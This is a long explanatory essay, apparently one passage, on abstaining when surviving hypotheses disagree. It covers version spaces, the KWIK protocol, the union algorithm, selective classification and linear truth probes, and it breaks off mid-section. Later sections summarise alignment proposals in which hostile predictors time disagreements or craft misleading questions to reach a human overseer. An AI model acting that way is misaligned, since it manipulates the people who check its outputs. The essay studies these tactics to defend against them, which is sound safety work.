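# Abstaining when surviving hypotheses disagree: version spaces, KWIK learning and truth probes

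## Surviving hypotheses, truth probes and the decision to abstain

A learner with only a few labelled examples can usually find more than one rule that fits them all, but those rules may disagree on the next question. Machine learning systems usually settle on one of these rules, often the first that training reaches, and use it to answer everything. A more cautious learner keeps every rule that fits and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it abstains or asks a person for the correct answer. Computer scientists have studied this approach since the 1970s. AI safety researchers took it up later because, under certain conditions, it guarantees no wrong answers, rather than just a low error rate.

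A *hypothesis* is a rule that gives an answer, here usually true or false, to every question. "An email is spam if it contains the word *invoice*" is a bad hypothesis, but it still counts as one because it gives an answer for every email. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses that fit every label seen so far, and its members are the *surviving hypotheses*, or survivors. A single email that contains "invoice" and is labeled "not spam" permanently removes the invoice rule from the version space.

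### Five probes that fit the same labels

A *truth probe* is a classifier, usually linear, that scores a statement as true or false from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. Each probe is a hypothesis about which statements are true. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and classifies the statement as true if the sum exceeds a threshold. To find the weights, the builder needs some statements with *trusted labels*, which are true-or-false answers from a source the builder takes to be correct, such as a person who carefully checks "Ethanol boils at 78 °C" in a handbook and marks it true.

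Suppose a builder ends up with five probes, and all five fit all the trusted labels. (The example is invented, and tidier than any real set of probes would be.) Probe A tracks whether a statement is true. Probe B tracks what most people believe, and probe C what a character in the prompt endorses. Probe D responds to official-sounding wording and probe E to positive sentiment. Two of the labelled statements and two new ones might look like this:

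| Statement and setting | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled true: "Access to clean drinking water affords children excellent protection against cholera." A nurse in the prompt agrees. | true | true | true | true | true |
| Labelled false: "ugh, the moon's just a lump of rotten cheese." The nurse rejects it. | false | false | false | false | false |
| New: "Plants exposed to sunlight release beneficial oxygen into the atmosphere." A teacher in the prompt agrees. | true | true | true | true | true |
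| New: "The magnificent Great Wall of China is discernible to the unaided eye from the lunar surface." A tour guide in the prompt agrees. | false | true | true | true | true |

The Great Wall claim is a popular error, and the example assumes that most people believe it.

All five probes survive because truth, popularity, endorsement, formality and cheerfulness happened to coincide in the labelled statements. A label rules out a hypothesis only if the hypothesis misclassifies that statement, so a thousand more statements like the clean-water one would rule out none of the five.

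The number of labels matters as well. Ten true-or-false labels have 1,024 possible combinations, so a starting set of a million hypotheses has, on average, nearly a thousand members consistent with each. The starting set of linear probes is infinite. Let w be the list of weights and x the list of activations for one statement, so that the score is w·x. If there are fewer labelled statements than weights, some nonzero list v satisfies v·x = 0 for every labelled statement. A probe with weights w + v then gives the same scores as the original on all of them, because (w + v)·x = w·x. On other statements the two probes' scores can differ by any amount, because v can have any length. A builder with thousands of activations per statement and a few hundred labels therefore has infinitely many surviving probes rather than five.

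The *disagreement region* is the set of questions on which at least two surviving hypotheses give different answers. It contains the Great Wall statement but not the statement about plants. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) write V[S] for the members of a hypothesis set V that classify every labelled question in S correctly. If V is the full starting set, V[S] is the version space. A question x lies in the disagreement region of V when V[(x, true)] and V[(x, false)] each contain at least one hypothesis (the paper's labels are +1 and −1 rather than true and false).

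The *unanimity rule* is to answer if all surviving hypotheses give the same answer, and otherwise to abstain. Under this rule the learner answers "true" to the statement about plants and abstains on the Great Wall, where a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer by four to one. Votes are a poor guide here because nobody selected the five probes to be independent. A builder could swing almost any vote towards official-sounding statements by adding ten near-copies of probe D, whereas adding exact copies of a surviving hypothesis leaves the disagreement region unchanged.

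Another shortcut, abstaining only when a single probe's score is close to the threshold, can miss inputs on which the surviving probes disagree. In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) examined this shortcut for a small neural network whose output ran from 0 to 1, and counted outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain. The target concept had two separate parts, and the first random sample contained no positive example from one of them. The trained network still drew sharp boundaries. After ten rounds of asking for labels only where the output was uncertain, the procedure had concentrated on the part it already had examples of and missed the other entirely. The disagreement region, which depends on the differences among all the networks that fit the data, is generally much larger than the region where one fitted network gives intermediate scores.

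If one of the surviving hypotheses is true, meaning that it gives the correct answer to every question, then any answer they all share is correct. Nobody needs to know which survivor is the true one. The argument assumes that the true hypothesis was in the set from the start, which learning theorists call *realizability*. In the example, realizability holds if probe A, one of the five, tracks truth without exception.

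### The tank parable

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues introduced the problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They used a parable, which they credit to Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in which the US army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They recheck the photographs and find that all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American tanks under cloud, and that the network had learned to sort the pictures by brightness.

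This story is best treated only as a parable. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, calls it a fable and gives a different version, in which the photographs show the same field with and without enemy tanks. Such variation is typical of folklore. Taylor and colleagues add a similar story that is second-hand but has a named witness, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who told them about his own laboratory. Staff there had prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days, and a classifier sorted the bugs with remarkable accuracy by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

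Taylor and colleagues call the general problem *inductive ambiguity identification*, a name they take from Soares and Fallenstein (2014). The aim is a learner that detects when its training data leave a classification under-determined and asks the user only when it has to. In a two-hypothesis version of the tank parable, the user cares about either the type of tank or the brightness. Both hypotheses fit every training photograph. They disagree on a picture of an American tank in sunshine, so the learner abstains and a person supplies the label. The label "American" rules out the brightness hypothesis, which more pictures of Soviet tanks on sunny days could not have done.

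The Arbital page adds a complication to the parable. Brightness is a very simple concept, so a learner might well reach it first and then refine it. It would show the user meaningless fields of pixels at intermediate levels of light and ask which of them are tanks. The user would answer "not tanks" each time, and the learner would conclude that only very sunny pictures count. Its questions would never reveal the ambiguity between tanks and brightness, because every hypothesis in its version space was a brightness threshold, and these disagree only about intermediate levels. Disagreement exposes an ambiguity only if the version space contains both of the competing ideas. Similarly, five probes that all tracked popular belief, with slightly different thresholds, would not help with the Great Wall.

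A commenter on the page doubts that induction is the hard part. The commenter argues that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about the two proposed classifications, and that the difficulty is motivating it to use that prediction. The reply in the thread is that a system which relies on induction to learn what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot presuppose the solution each time it makes a basic induction. The objection seems half right for truth probes. A capable language model may well represent the difference between what is true and what people believe, but the builder with five probes still has to find out which probes track truth and which track belief.

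### Where the rule comes from

Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, introduced the version space to represent every rule consistent with the training data. Each new instance eliminates the rules that conflict with it. His application was Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Mitchell (1982) described a search that uses the fact that some concepts are more general than others. Cohn and colleagues explain that the learner can keep just the most specific and most general concepts that still fit the data, since all the others that fit lie between them.

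In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) include an explicit third answer. Their learner produces a program that outputs "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call the learner *reliable* if the program outputs "Yes" only on positive instances and "No" only on negative ones. They point out that reliability alone is trivial, since a program that always outputs "I don't know" never errs. They therefore also require the learner to be *useful*, which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program's chance of outputting "I don't know" on a fresh example is below ε. The user chooses δ and ε in advance.

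Rivest and Sloan illustrate this with the American tax authority's definition of a dependent, which combines age, income, family relation and several other conditions. A teacher breaks the definition into simple parts and teaches one part per lesson. For each part, the learner keeps a list of all the formulas that fit the examples so far, which is a version space written out in full. The learner uses an example in a later lesson only if all the formulas on each earlier list agree about it. The final program may fail to classify a great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. They accept this because such cases are very rare and "I don't know" is better than a misclassification.

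Cohn, Atlas and Ladner used the disagreement region differently, to choose which points to label. They call it the region of uncertainty, a term that also appears in the group's earlier conference paper, *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*. In their simplest case, the learner must locate a rectangle in the plane from points labelled as inside or outside it. Many rectangles fit the labelled points, and the region of uncertainty is the area where those rectangles differ. Labelling a point in that area always rules out some rectangles, while labelling a point elsewhere rules out none, because the surviving rectangles already agree about it. So the learner draws unlabelled points, which are easy to obtain, and asks for a label only when a point falls in the region of uncertainty. They mention speech recognition as a suitable field, since recordings are plentiful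 and labelling them is slow.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) introduced the best-known form of this approach, KWIK learning, in *Knows What It Knows*. A KWIK learner must give no wrong answers, except with a small preset probability, and must keep its abstentions within a limit whatever the order of questions. They came to the idea from reinforcement learning, where a program's actions affect which situations it meets next, so one cannot assume a fixed distribution of questions.

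KWIK appealed to Taylor and colleagues eight years later in large part because it doesn't assume a fixed distribution. They wanted guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and they cited KWIK as a precedent. They also considered conformal prediction, which produces sets of candidate answers that contain the right one, for example, about 95 percent of the time. They judged it insufficient for cases in which even one error could be highly undesirable. But they noted that KWIK had efficient algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that realizability was a strong assumption.

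### Abstaining and querying

A learner *abstains* when it gives no answer and *queries* when it obtains the label. The two often occur together, but a learner can do either without the other.

Rivest and Sloan's finished program can answer "I don't know", but training is over by then, so it receives no label after abstaining. The learner that Cohn and colleagues describe uses the disagreement region during training to choose which labels to query, and afterwards a single trained network classifies every input without abstaining. KWIK combines abstaining with querying, since the learner receives an observation of the correct answer each time it abstains. Zhang and Chaudhuri have a similar arrangement in mind for credit-card fraud and medical diagnosis, where a human takes a closer look at the cases on which the program abstains.

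If the builder abstains on the Great Wall statement without having it checked, all five probes survive, and the same statement will lead to another abstention next week. If the builder pays somebody to check it, the label "false" removes B, C, D and E. Few queries remove that many. A true statement in gloomy language, about a famine for instance, might remove only E. A query takes a person's attention once, but it can settle many later questions that would otherwise go unanswered.

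### Three assumptions

Agreement among the surviving hypotheses guarantees a correct answer only if one of them is the true hypothesis. In the example, only probe A disagreed with the others about the Great Wall statement. Without A, probes B, C, D and E all classify the statement as true, so the learner doesn't abstain and gives a false answer with no sign that anything is wrong.

The labels must also be correct. Suppose A is in the set, but the person who checks the Great Wall statement shares the popular belief and labels it true. That label removes A and leaves the other four, so the learner is in the same position as if A had never been in the set, except that a trusted label now agrees with the four. Elimination is permanent under the basic rule, so later correct labels cannot bring A back. They can remove the other four, which would empty the version space and at least show the builder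 that something has gone wrong.

Finally, somebody must be able to label the disputed questions. In the tank parable, anyone with a recognition chart can do it. The user who faced a field of grey pixels could not, at least not in a way that conveyed what they wanted. The problem is worse for truth probes, because a good part of their appeal is that they might classify statements people cannot check. If the surviving probes disagree on such a statement, the builder can abstain and look for a checkable statement on which the same probes also disagree. Whether one exists depends on the probes. A and B disagree on any popular error that a reference book corrects. But a probe that matched the truth on everything people can check, and differed from it only on statements they cannot, would stay in the version space with A however many labels the builder collected.

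## Answering only when every surviving hypothesis agrees

The unanimity rule is worth using only if the number of times the learner abstains is limited. If the starting set of hypotheses is finite, there is a limit, and it depends only on how many hypotheses the set contains. Li and colleagues showed this within the KWIK protocol, which specifies who picks the questions and when the learner sees a label.

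### The KWIK protocol

The protocol is a repeated game between a learner and an *environment*, which is whatever supplies the questions and labels. One run goes as follows.

1. The learner and the environment both know the starting set of hypotheses, H, and two numbers, ε and δ.
2. The environment picks the true hypothesis h* from H without revealing it.
3. The environment picks a question x and shows it to the learner.
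4. The learner outputs either an answer or the symbol ⊥, which means "I don't know".
5. If the learner answers, its answer must lie within ε of the correct one, h*(x). A single answer further off makes the whole run a failure.
6. If the learner outputs ⊥, it observes the correct answer or, in some versions, a noisy reading of it. If it answers, it observes nothing.
7. The game returns to step 3.

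An algorithm meets the KWIK standard if the probability of a failed run is at most δ and the number of ⊥ outputs in a run never exceeds a bound B(ε, δ). Ideally, B grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the quantities that describe H. The environment chooses the true hypothesis and the sequence of questions adversarially, so the bound must hold for every choice of both.

The accuracy parameter ε and the confidence parameter δ are unnecessary when the answers are true or false and the labels are always correct. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, an answer within, say, 0.1 of the correct one must be the correct one, and δ can be zero because nothing is random. The parameters matter when the learner's observations are noisy. In the simplest case that Li and colleagues consider, the learner must state the probability that a biased coin comes up heads, and it sees the result of one toss each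 time it outputs ⊥. It needs (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses. To get within 0.1 of the true probability with at most a 5 percent chance of failure, it has to output ⊥ 185 times before its first answer.

### The enumeration algorithm

For a finite set of K hypotheses and noise-free labels, Li and colleagues give the *enumeration algorithm*, which follows the unanimity rule and queries the label whenever it abstains.

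1. Put all K hypotheses in the version space.
2. Take the next question x and work out the answer that each surviving hypothesis gives to it.
3. If all the answers are the same, output that answer and return to step 2.
4. If at least two answers differ, output ⊥ and observe the correct answer y.
5. Remove every hypothesis whose answer to x was not y, and return to step 2.

Every answer the algorithm gives is correct, because the true hypothesis is always among the hypotheses that agree on it. The true hypothesis is in the version space at the start, and step 5 removes only hypotheses that contradict a label, which the true one never does.

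The algorithm also abstains at most K − 1 times. It abstains only when two surviving hypotheses disagree, and the label it then receives eliminates at least one of them. The version space starts with K hypotheses and always keeps the true one, so at most K − 1 can be eliminated. Neither proof uses any fact about where the questions come from.

The paper illustrates the bound with a bar. One of the regulars is an instigator, and a fight breaks out whenever that person is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner knows who is in the bar each night but not who the instigator and peacemaker are. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who only memorised past outcomes might have to say "I don't know" once for each. But there are only 90 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so enumeration abstains at most 89 times. If all ten regulars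 turn up, it doesn't need to abstain, because the peacemaker must be there and every hypothesis predicts a quiet night. If three turn up on the first night, the hypotheses disagree. A fight would then leave 21 of the 90 hypotheses (three possible instigators times seven possible absent peacemakers), and a quiet night would leave 69.

### A run with five probes

The example below follows the five probes introduced earlier. Probe A tracks truth, B popular belief, C what a character in the prompt endorses, D official-sounding wording and E positive sentiment. The questions are invented, and I assume that most people believe the myths about brains and bats. A dash marks a probe that an earlier label has removed.

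| | Statement and setting | A | B | C | D | E | Output | Label | Survivors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Regular handwashing affords excellent protection against many infections." A doctor agrees. | true | true | true | true | true | true | none | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | "The sinking of the Titanic resulted in the deaths of more than one thousand persons." A historian agrees. | true | true | true | true | false | ⊥ | true | A, B, C, D |
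| 3 | "yay, chocolate cures the flu!!" A nurse rejects it. | false | false | false | false | – | false | none | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | "Human beings utilise only ten percent of their cerebral tissue." A neurologist rejects it. | false | true | false | true | – | ⊥ | false | A, C |
| 5 | "bats are blind, everyone knows that" A zoologist rejects it. | false | – | false | – | – | false | none | A, C |
| 6 | "A goldfish remembers nothing for longer than three seconds." A pet-shop owner agrees. | false | – | true | – | – | ⊥ | false | A |
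| 7 | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A tour guide agrees. | false | – | – | – | – | false | none | A |

The learner answers four questions, all correctly, and abstains on three, one fewer than the limit of four. The label on question 4 removes two probes at once because B and D both misclassify it. A label on one question can also let the learner answer another that looks unrelated. The learner can answer question 3, the cheerful claim about chocolate, only because the label on the Titanic claim has already removed probe E, which would have classified the chocolate claim as true.

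The number of abstentions depends heavily on the order of the questions. If questions 4 and 5 swap places, the label on the bats removes only B, the label on the brain then removes only D, and the learner abstains four times. If the Great Wall question comes first, its label removes B, C, D and E, and the learner abstains only once. Under the KWIK protocol the environment chooses the order, so a builder can't choose to put the Great Wall first.

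In Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum's *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, the learner sees the correct answer after every question, including those it has answered. This would make no difference in the table, since correct labels on questions 1, 3, 5 and 7 remove no hypotheses. But if the true hypothesis were missing, a label on a unanimous question could expose a wrong answer and even empty the version space, which would warn the builder. Under the protocol of Li and colleagues, the learner never sees labels on unanimous questions. With true-or-false answers, the version space then cannot become empty, because whenever the surviving hypotheses disagree, at least one of them matches the label. A builder who wants the warning has to get labels for occasional questions on which the probes agree.

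### Sets that need all K − 1 abstentions

Some sets of K hypotheses reach the K − 1 bound, so it cannot be lowered for every set. Suppose one hypothesis is true and each of the other K − 1 gives the wrong answer to exactly one question, a different question in each case. If all K − 1 of those questions arrive, the learner abstains on every one, because each time a single survivor disagrees with the rest and the label removes only that survivor.

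Sayedi and colleagues describe a set of this kind whose members are called singletons. The questions are all the strings of n binary digits, and each hypothesis answers "true" to one string and "false" to all the others. Until the learner has seen the string whose correct answer is "true", any new string might be it. With 20 digits, if that string comes last, the learner abstains on all 1,048,575 others, and the correct answer to each of them is "false".

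They also state that the bound is exact whenever every group of two or more hypotheses from the set has some question on which exactly one member answers "true" or exactly one answers "false". The environment can then keep picking such questions and making the majority right, so that each label removes only one hypothesis. Simple cut-offs satisfy this condition because, in any group of rules of the form "true for every number up to a", only the rule with the highest a answers "true" at that number.

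A learner that must never be wrong can't let the majority overrule a single hypothesis that disagrees. The majority is right every time in these examples, but in another run the other hypothesis could be the true one, and the learner couldn't tell, because every survivor fits all the labels it has seen. Any answer to a disputed question would be wrong under at least one survivor, so the learner has to abstain on all of them. It gains nothing by abstaining on undisputed questions, because their labels remove no hypotheses. Enumeration therefore abstains as rarely as any rule that never errs, on any sequence of questions. If that is still too often, the builder has to accept some risk of error or start with a smaller set of hypotheses.

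The bound is of little practical use for large sets. A million hypotheses could require 999,999 checks, and a person who spent ten minutes on each would need about eighty years of full-time work. According to *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015), enumeration also appeared independently in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner requests its own labels, and its main drawback in both settings is that storing every hypothesis can take an exponential amount of memory. The set of all linear probes is infinite, so a builder who starts with it can't list the hypotheses at all, and K − 1 gives no limit.

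### Combining several learners

Some infinite hypothesis sets have finite KWIK bounds because a few observations determine everything else. For example, two points determine a straight line. The *union algorithm* of Li and colleagues combines learners for several such sets when we don't know which one contains the true hypothesis. Suppose there are k learners, and learner i has its own hypothesis set and a bound Bᵢ on abstentions.

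1. Give the question to every learner that is still active.
2. If they all give the same answer, output it.
3. If any of them outputs ⊥, or if two of their answers differ, output ⊥ and observe the correct answer.
4. Pass the correct answer to the learners that output ⊥, drop every learner that gave a wrong answer, and take the next question.

The learner whose set contains the true hypothesis never gives a wrong answer, so it is never dropped, and any answer all the active learners agree on is correct. At most B₁ + … + Bₖ abstentions occur because some learner outputs ⊥. The rest occur because two learners give different answers. Each such disagreement eliminates at least one learner, so there are at most k − 1 of them. The total number of abstentions is therefore at most B₁ + … + Bₖ + k − 1.

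In the paper's example, one learner assumes that the correct answer is the distance from x to some unknown point on a line, and the other assumes that it is a straight-line function of x. Both output ⊥ for x = 2 and observe the answer 2, then output ⊥ for x = 8 and observe 4. The only point at distance 2 from 2 and distance 4 from 8 is 4, so the distance learner answers 3 for x = 1. The other learner answers 5/3, using the straight line through the two observations. Because these answers differ, the combined learner outputs ⊥ for the third time. It observes 3 and uses only the distance learner from then on.

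The conference paper misprints the general bound as (1 − k) plus the sum of the learners' bounds, when the first term should be k − 1. The error doesn't show in the example, where each of the two learners has a bound of 2, because 1 − 2 + 2 + 2 coincidentally equals the three abstentions that occurred. But if 60 hypotheses are split into lists of 10, 20 and 30 and enumeration is run on each, the separate bounds are 9, 19 and 29. These add up to 57, and k − 1 adds 2, for a total of 59, the same bound enumeration gives for all 60 hypotheses at once. The printed formula gives 55, which is too low because the full set can require 59 abstentions.

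A builder of truth probes who is unsure which layer of a language model holds a true probe could run one learner per layer. By the union bound, a layer that turns out to be useless adds at most one more abstention than that layer's own bound. An extra layer therefore adds few abstentions when its bound is small, and it makes it less likely that the true hypothesis is missing from the start.

### One label a day

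A KWIK learner receives a label every time it abstains, however often that is. In *Active learning for opaque predictors*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a setting where human attention is much scarcer, in which AI systems act on predictions of what a human would say and seldom ask the human. He worries mainly that such a system might keep making bad predictions about situations that are rarely checked, so that nobody corrects them. He regards this as more fundamental than the danger that a handful of errors could be catastrophic, which he leaves for later.

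In his version the system answers N = 100,000 questions a day, and there is time to get a human's response to exactly one of them. A day goes well if all 100,000 predictions are acceptably good, and badly otherwise. The problem is to pick the one question each day so that the total number of bad days is as small as possible. Christiano measures predictions by *log loss*, which charges a predictor −log₂ p bits when it gave probability p to the answer that turned out to be correct. He makes these assumptions:

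- Some algorithm, which he calls GoodEnough, makes acceptably good predictions. Any predictor whose expected loss over a day is less than 1 bit above GoodEnough's is acceptable too.
- On any sequence of labelled questions, the system's own predictor accumulates at most R = 10 bits more loss than GoodEnough.
- Each day's questions come independently from the same fixed distribution.
- The predictor's errors may be adversarial, and a solution must work even then.

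The naive strategy is to ask the human one random question each day. On a bad day, the predictor's expected loss exceeds GoodEnough's by at least 1 bit over 100,000 questions, so a random question reveals at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average. The total excess can never pass 10 bits, so the strategy may take N × R = 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years, to reach that limit.

Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer bad days than the smaller of 2ᴿ and N, which is about 1,000 here. His worst case resembles the sets that need all K − 1 abstentions. It has many equally probable models, each of which makes exactly one prediction that the others don't. With R = 10 there can be 1,024 of them. Each odd prediction carries only about a thousandth of the total weight, but together the thousand or so predictions keep the day's excess loss from falling below 1 bit. One label removes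 one model, so at one label a day the process takes nearly three years. A KWIK learner with the same models would abstain on all the disputed questions on the first day, and it would finish that day if somebody could answer about a thousand questions in time.

He says he would be very happy with a guarantee of at most 2ᴿ bad days, or with any bound that does not depend on N. The reason is clearer in a harder version of the problem, which interests him more. It has a separate question for every string of up to 100 binary digits, so N is about 2.5 × 10³⁰, and one bad answer deep in the tree can spoil all the answers that build on it.

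A predictor's errors could be adversarial in a case Christiano calls exotic, where the predictor cannot tell whether its observations come from the ordinary world or from a simulation that somebody controls for their own ends. Suppose it gives each possibility a 50 percent probability. The simulation hypothesis could match the ordinary one almost everywhere and differ in a few strategically chosen situations. The first human answer in one of those situations would rule it out, so the harm depends on how soon the system asks about one. He also thinks worst-case guarantees are worth having whether or not anyone takes simulations seriously.

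If the predictor kept an explicit list of weighted hypotheses, and hypotheses as good as GoodEnough held at least a thousandth of the weight, standard techniques would limit the number of bad days to 1,000. Each day the system would ask the human about a question on which the hypotheses disagreed most. But a powerful predictor may be opaque, with no list that anyone can inspect. Christiano considers using the predictor to identify questions it will answer badly, but a large loss doesn't show that there is anything to learn. Every predictor, including GoodEnough, does badly at guessing which number somebody will pick at random. The useful measure is how much worse the predictor does than GoodEnough, and there is no clear way to estimate that without access to the hypotheses.

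### Waiting for disputes to come up

Jessica Taylor, first author of the 2016 agenda with the tank parable, addressed a simplified form of the problem in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. There are n predictors that predict, for example, how a human would answer a question. One is good, the others may be "arbitrarily evil", and nobody knows which one is good. The aim is to imitate the human almost as well as the good predictor does.

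Taylor objects to searching for questions on which the predictors disagree. A hostile predictor can create a disagreement on any question by giving a different answer from the good predictor's. If the system searches for disagreements and sends them to the human, the hostile predictor can choose what the human reads. It could choose a question that does damage just by being read, perhaps a long text designed to mislead the reader. The hostile predictor would lose its standing afterwards, but that would not undo the harm.

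Taylor's system therefore takes questions only as they arrive and deals with each one before it sees the next. It checks whether the predictors that have scored well so far disagree significantly. If they do, the system asks the human, outputs the human's answer and scores every predictor against it. Otherwise, it outputs their consensus. Taylor notes that this resembles KWIK learning. A hostile predictor can still wait for a particular question and dissent to make the system ask the human. She argues that this gives it little power, because a question that arises in ordinary work is unlikely to be harmful to ask if the rest of the system is set up correctly.

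The argument depends heavily on that last condition, which holds for a system that answers routine questions from an organization's own staff. It is much less likely to hold for a public service, where anyone can submit any text and the "natural" stream of inputs already contains attacks.

Taylor hoped to prove that the number of questions the human must answer would grow not much faster than the number of predictors. When n predictors give definite true-or-false predictions and one of them is always right, enumeration needs at most n − 1 questions. Predictors that output probabilities require more, because one surprising answer from the human doesn't show that a predictor was wrong. Li and colleagues have a version of the union algorithm that handles this noise. With two predictors, it outputs the average when their probabilities differ by no more than ε. When they differ by more, it abstains,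 observes the outcome and adds to each predictor's running total of squared errors. After enough of these disputes, it uses the predictor with the lower total. For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives 819 disputes to decide between two predictors. For n predictors the number grows roughly as n ln n, which is about what Taylor wanted, as long as one predictor's probabilities are accurate.

Taylor concedes that the predictors might disagree when the system cannot conveniently stop and wait for a human. If predictions are definite, the enumeration bound limits how often this can happen, since each hostile predictor can force at most one pause before a label removes it. But no bound in this section limits when that pause comes, so a hostile predictor could agree with the good one for a year and then disagree in the middle of an emergency.

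Her partial remedy is to predict which questions will come up and settle some disputes in advance. This brings back the search she wanted to avoid, so she doesn't let it look at the predictors' internals or go through a huge number of possibilities. A search that weak can pass little information from the predictors to the human, so the predictors can't use it to deliver a carefully optimised question. But it will mostly find common disputes, which would soon have come up anyway, and is likely to miss a predictor that disagrees on one rare question.

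### Partial agreement

Hypotheses that output probabilities can agree partially, not just completely or not at all. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) uses this to build a program that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. The program keeps a weight for each model of the demonstrator and updates the weights as it observes the demonstrator. To choose an action, it takes the models with high weights and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks the demonstrator to act instead.

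Suppose two models remain. One gives "brake" a probability of 0.7 and "steer" 0.3, and the other gives each of them 0.5. The imitator brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.3 and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2. If both models were certain of the same action, the imitator would always take it. If they were certain of different actions, the minimum probability of each action would be zero and the imitator would always ask, as under the unanimity rule.

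A parameter α determines how much weight a model needs in order to be counted. The paper recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below the weight of the true demonstrator model, so that the true model is unlikely to drop out. The programmers have to estimate that weight, because they would not need imitation learning if they knew the true model.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a related idea to models that generate text or images. They start with k models, some of which are safe, without knowing which. An ordinary mixture, which picks one of the models at random and uses its output, is vulnerable to a single unsafe member. Their algorithm either returns an output or abstains, and its risk is competitive with that of the safest models. It requires the safe models to give appreciable probability to some of the same outputs, but two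 safe models can word their replies so differently that they share almost none. True-or-false questions avoid this difficulty because two hypotheses that are both correct about a statement give it the same answer.

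## Testing for disagreement without listing every hypothesis

Nobody can list all the linear probes, but a builder can apply the unanimity rule without a list. The rule depends only on whether one surviving probe answers "true" to the new question while another answers "false", and ordinary fitting software can search for both.

### Two fits for each question

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, use the following test for linear classifiers.

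1. Add the new question to the labelled ones with the label "true", and try to fit a hypothesis to the enlarged set.
2. Do the same with the label "false".
3. If both fits succeed, abstain. If only one succeeds, give the answer that succeeded.

If both fits succeed, the two fitted hypotheses match every earlier label and disagree on the new question, so the question is disputed. If only the "true" fit succeeds, no surviving hypothesis answers "false". If both fits fail, no hypothesis in the starting set matches the earlier labels, so the version space was already empty.

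The builder runs the test when a question arrives and doesn't have to map the disagreement region in advance. For linear classifiers, each fit checks whether a flat boundary can separate the true examples from the false ones. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite a check whose worst-case running time grows as mr³, where m is the number of labelled points and r is at most the smaller of m and the number of dimensions plus one. For 300 labels and one new question in a space of several thousand dimensions, mr³ is about eight billion, which is manageable for one question but adds up over millions. A builder who already has a fitted probe needs only one new fit, for the opposite answer, because the probe shows that its own answer is possible.

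The method of Cohn and colleagues requests a label under exactly this condition. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2011) describes it as the least one can expect of a reasonable active learner, since it never requests a label it could have inferred. He also points out that it doesn't rank the questions. It treats a question that splits the surviving hypotheses in half the same as one on which a single hypothesis differs from the rest.

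### When the fit is only approximate

The test is reliable only if the fitting procedure is. The more serious error is missing a hypothesis that fits all the labelled statements, because the learner then treats a disputed question as settled and may answer it wrongly. If the procedure instead accepts a hypothesis that misclassifies one of the labelled statements, the learner may abstain on a question it could have answered.

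The second error is a real risk with neural networks, because a training run that fails to fit all the labels might have succeeded from another starting point. The risk is lower with linear probes. Fitting them is a linear programming problem, and apart from rounding errors, a solver either finds weights that fit all the labels or proves that none exist.

Even with linear probes, noisy labels may leave no hypothesis that fits every label. The builder then has to find the hypothesis with the fewest errors, which is computationally hard. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, replace the yes-or-no test with a *disbelief index*. They find the hypothesis with the lowest error rate on the labelled data, then the lowest-error hypothesis that gives the opposite answer to the new question. The index is the difference between the two error rates. An index of 0.03 on 100 labels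 means that the second hypothesis makes three more mistakes than the first, and an index of zero means that both fit the labels equally well. When some hypothesis fits every label, the questions with an index of zero are therefore exactly those on which the surviving hypotheses disagree.

They couldn't compute the index exactly, so they approximated it with support vector machines, a standard method for fitting linear boundaries. To force the opposite answer, they added the new question to the training data with ten times the weight of all the other examples combined. The results varied a lot with the training sample, so they repeated the calculation on 11 resampled versions of the data and took the median.

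In tests on six medical datasets, with 100 training examples and 200 test examples at a time, the index gave lower error than the usual practice of abstaining near the boundary on five datasets and made no clear difference on the sixth, a hepatitis dataset. On the Pima dataset, abstaining near the boundary never brought the error below 8 percent, however often the classifier abstained. With the index, the error fell steadily to zero as the classifier abstained more. These results are good evidence that even an imperfect search for a dissenter is useful, but they don't restore the guarantee. If the search misses the best dissenter, the index comes out too high and the learner answers too often.

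In *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017) similarly consider it a great simplification that one constrained fit can replace the seemingly hopeless task of checking that infinitely many functions agree. But they still call that fit a difficult problem, and in practice heuristics can only estimate its solution.

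### Which activations a linear probe settles

For linear probes with correct labels, a simple geometric condition shows which questions are settled. Consider probes whose threshold is zero, so that a probe with weights w classifies activations x as true if w·x is positive and false if it is negative. (A score of exactly zero counts as neither. A probe with another threshold fits the same scheme if the builder appends a constant 1 to every activation vector, since the weight on that entry then does the work of the threshold.)

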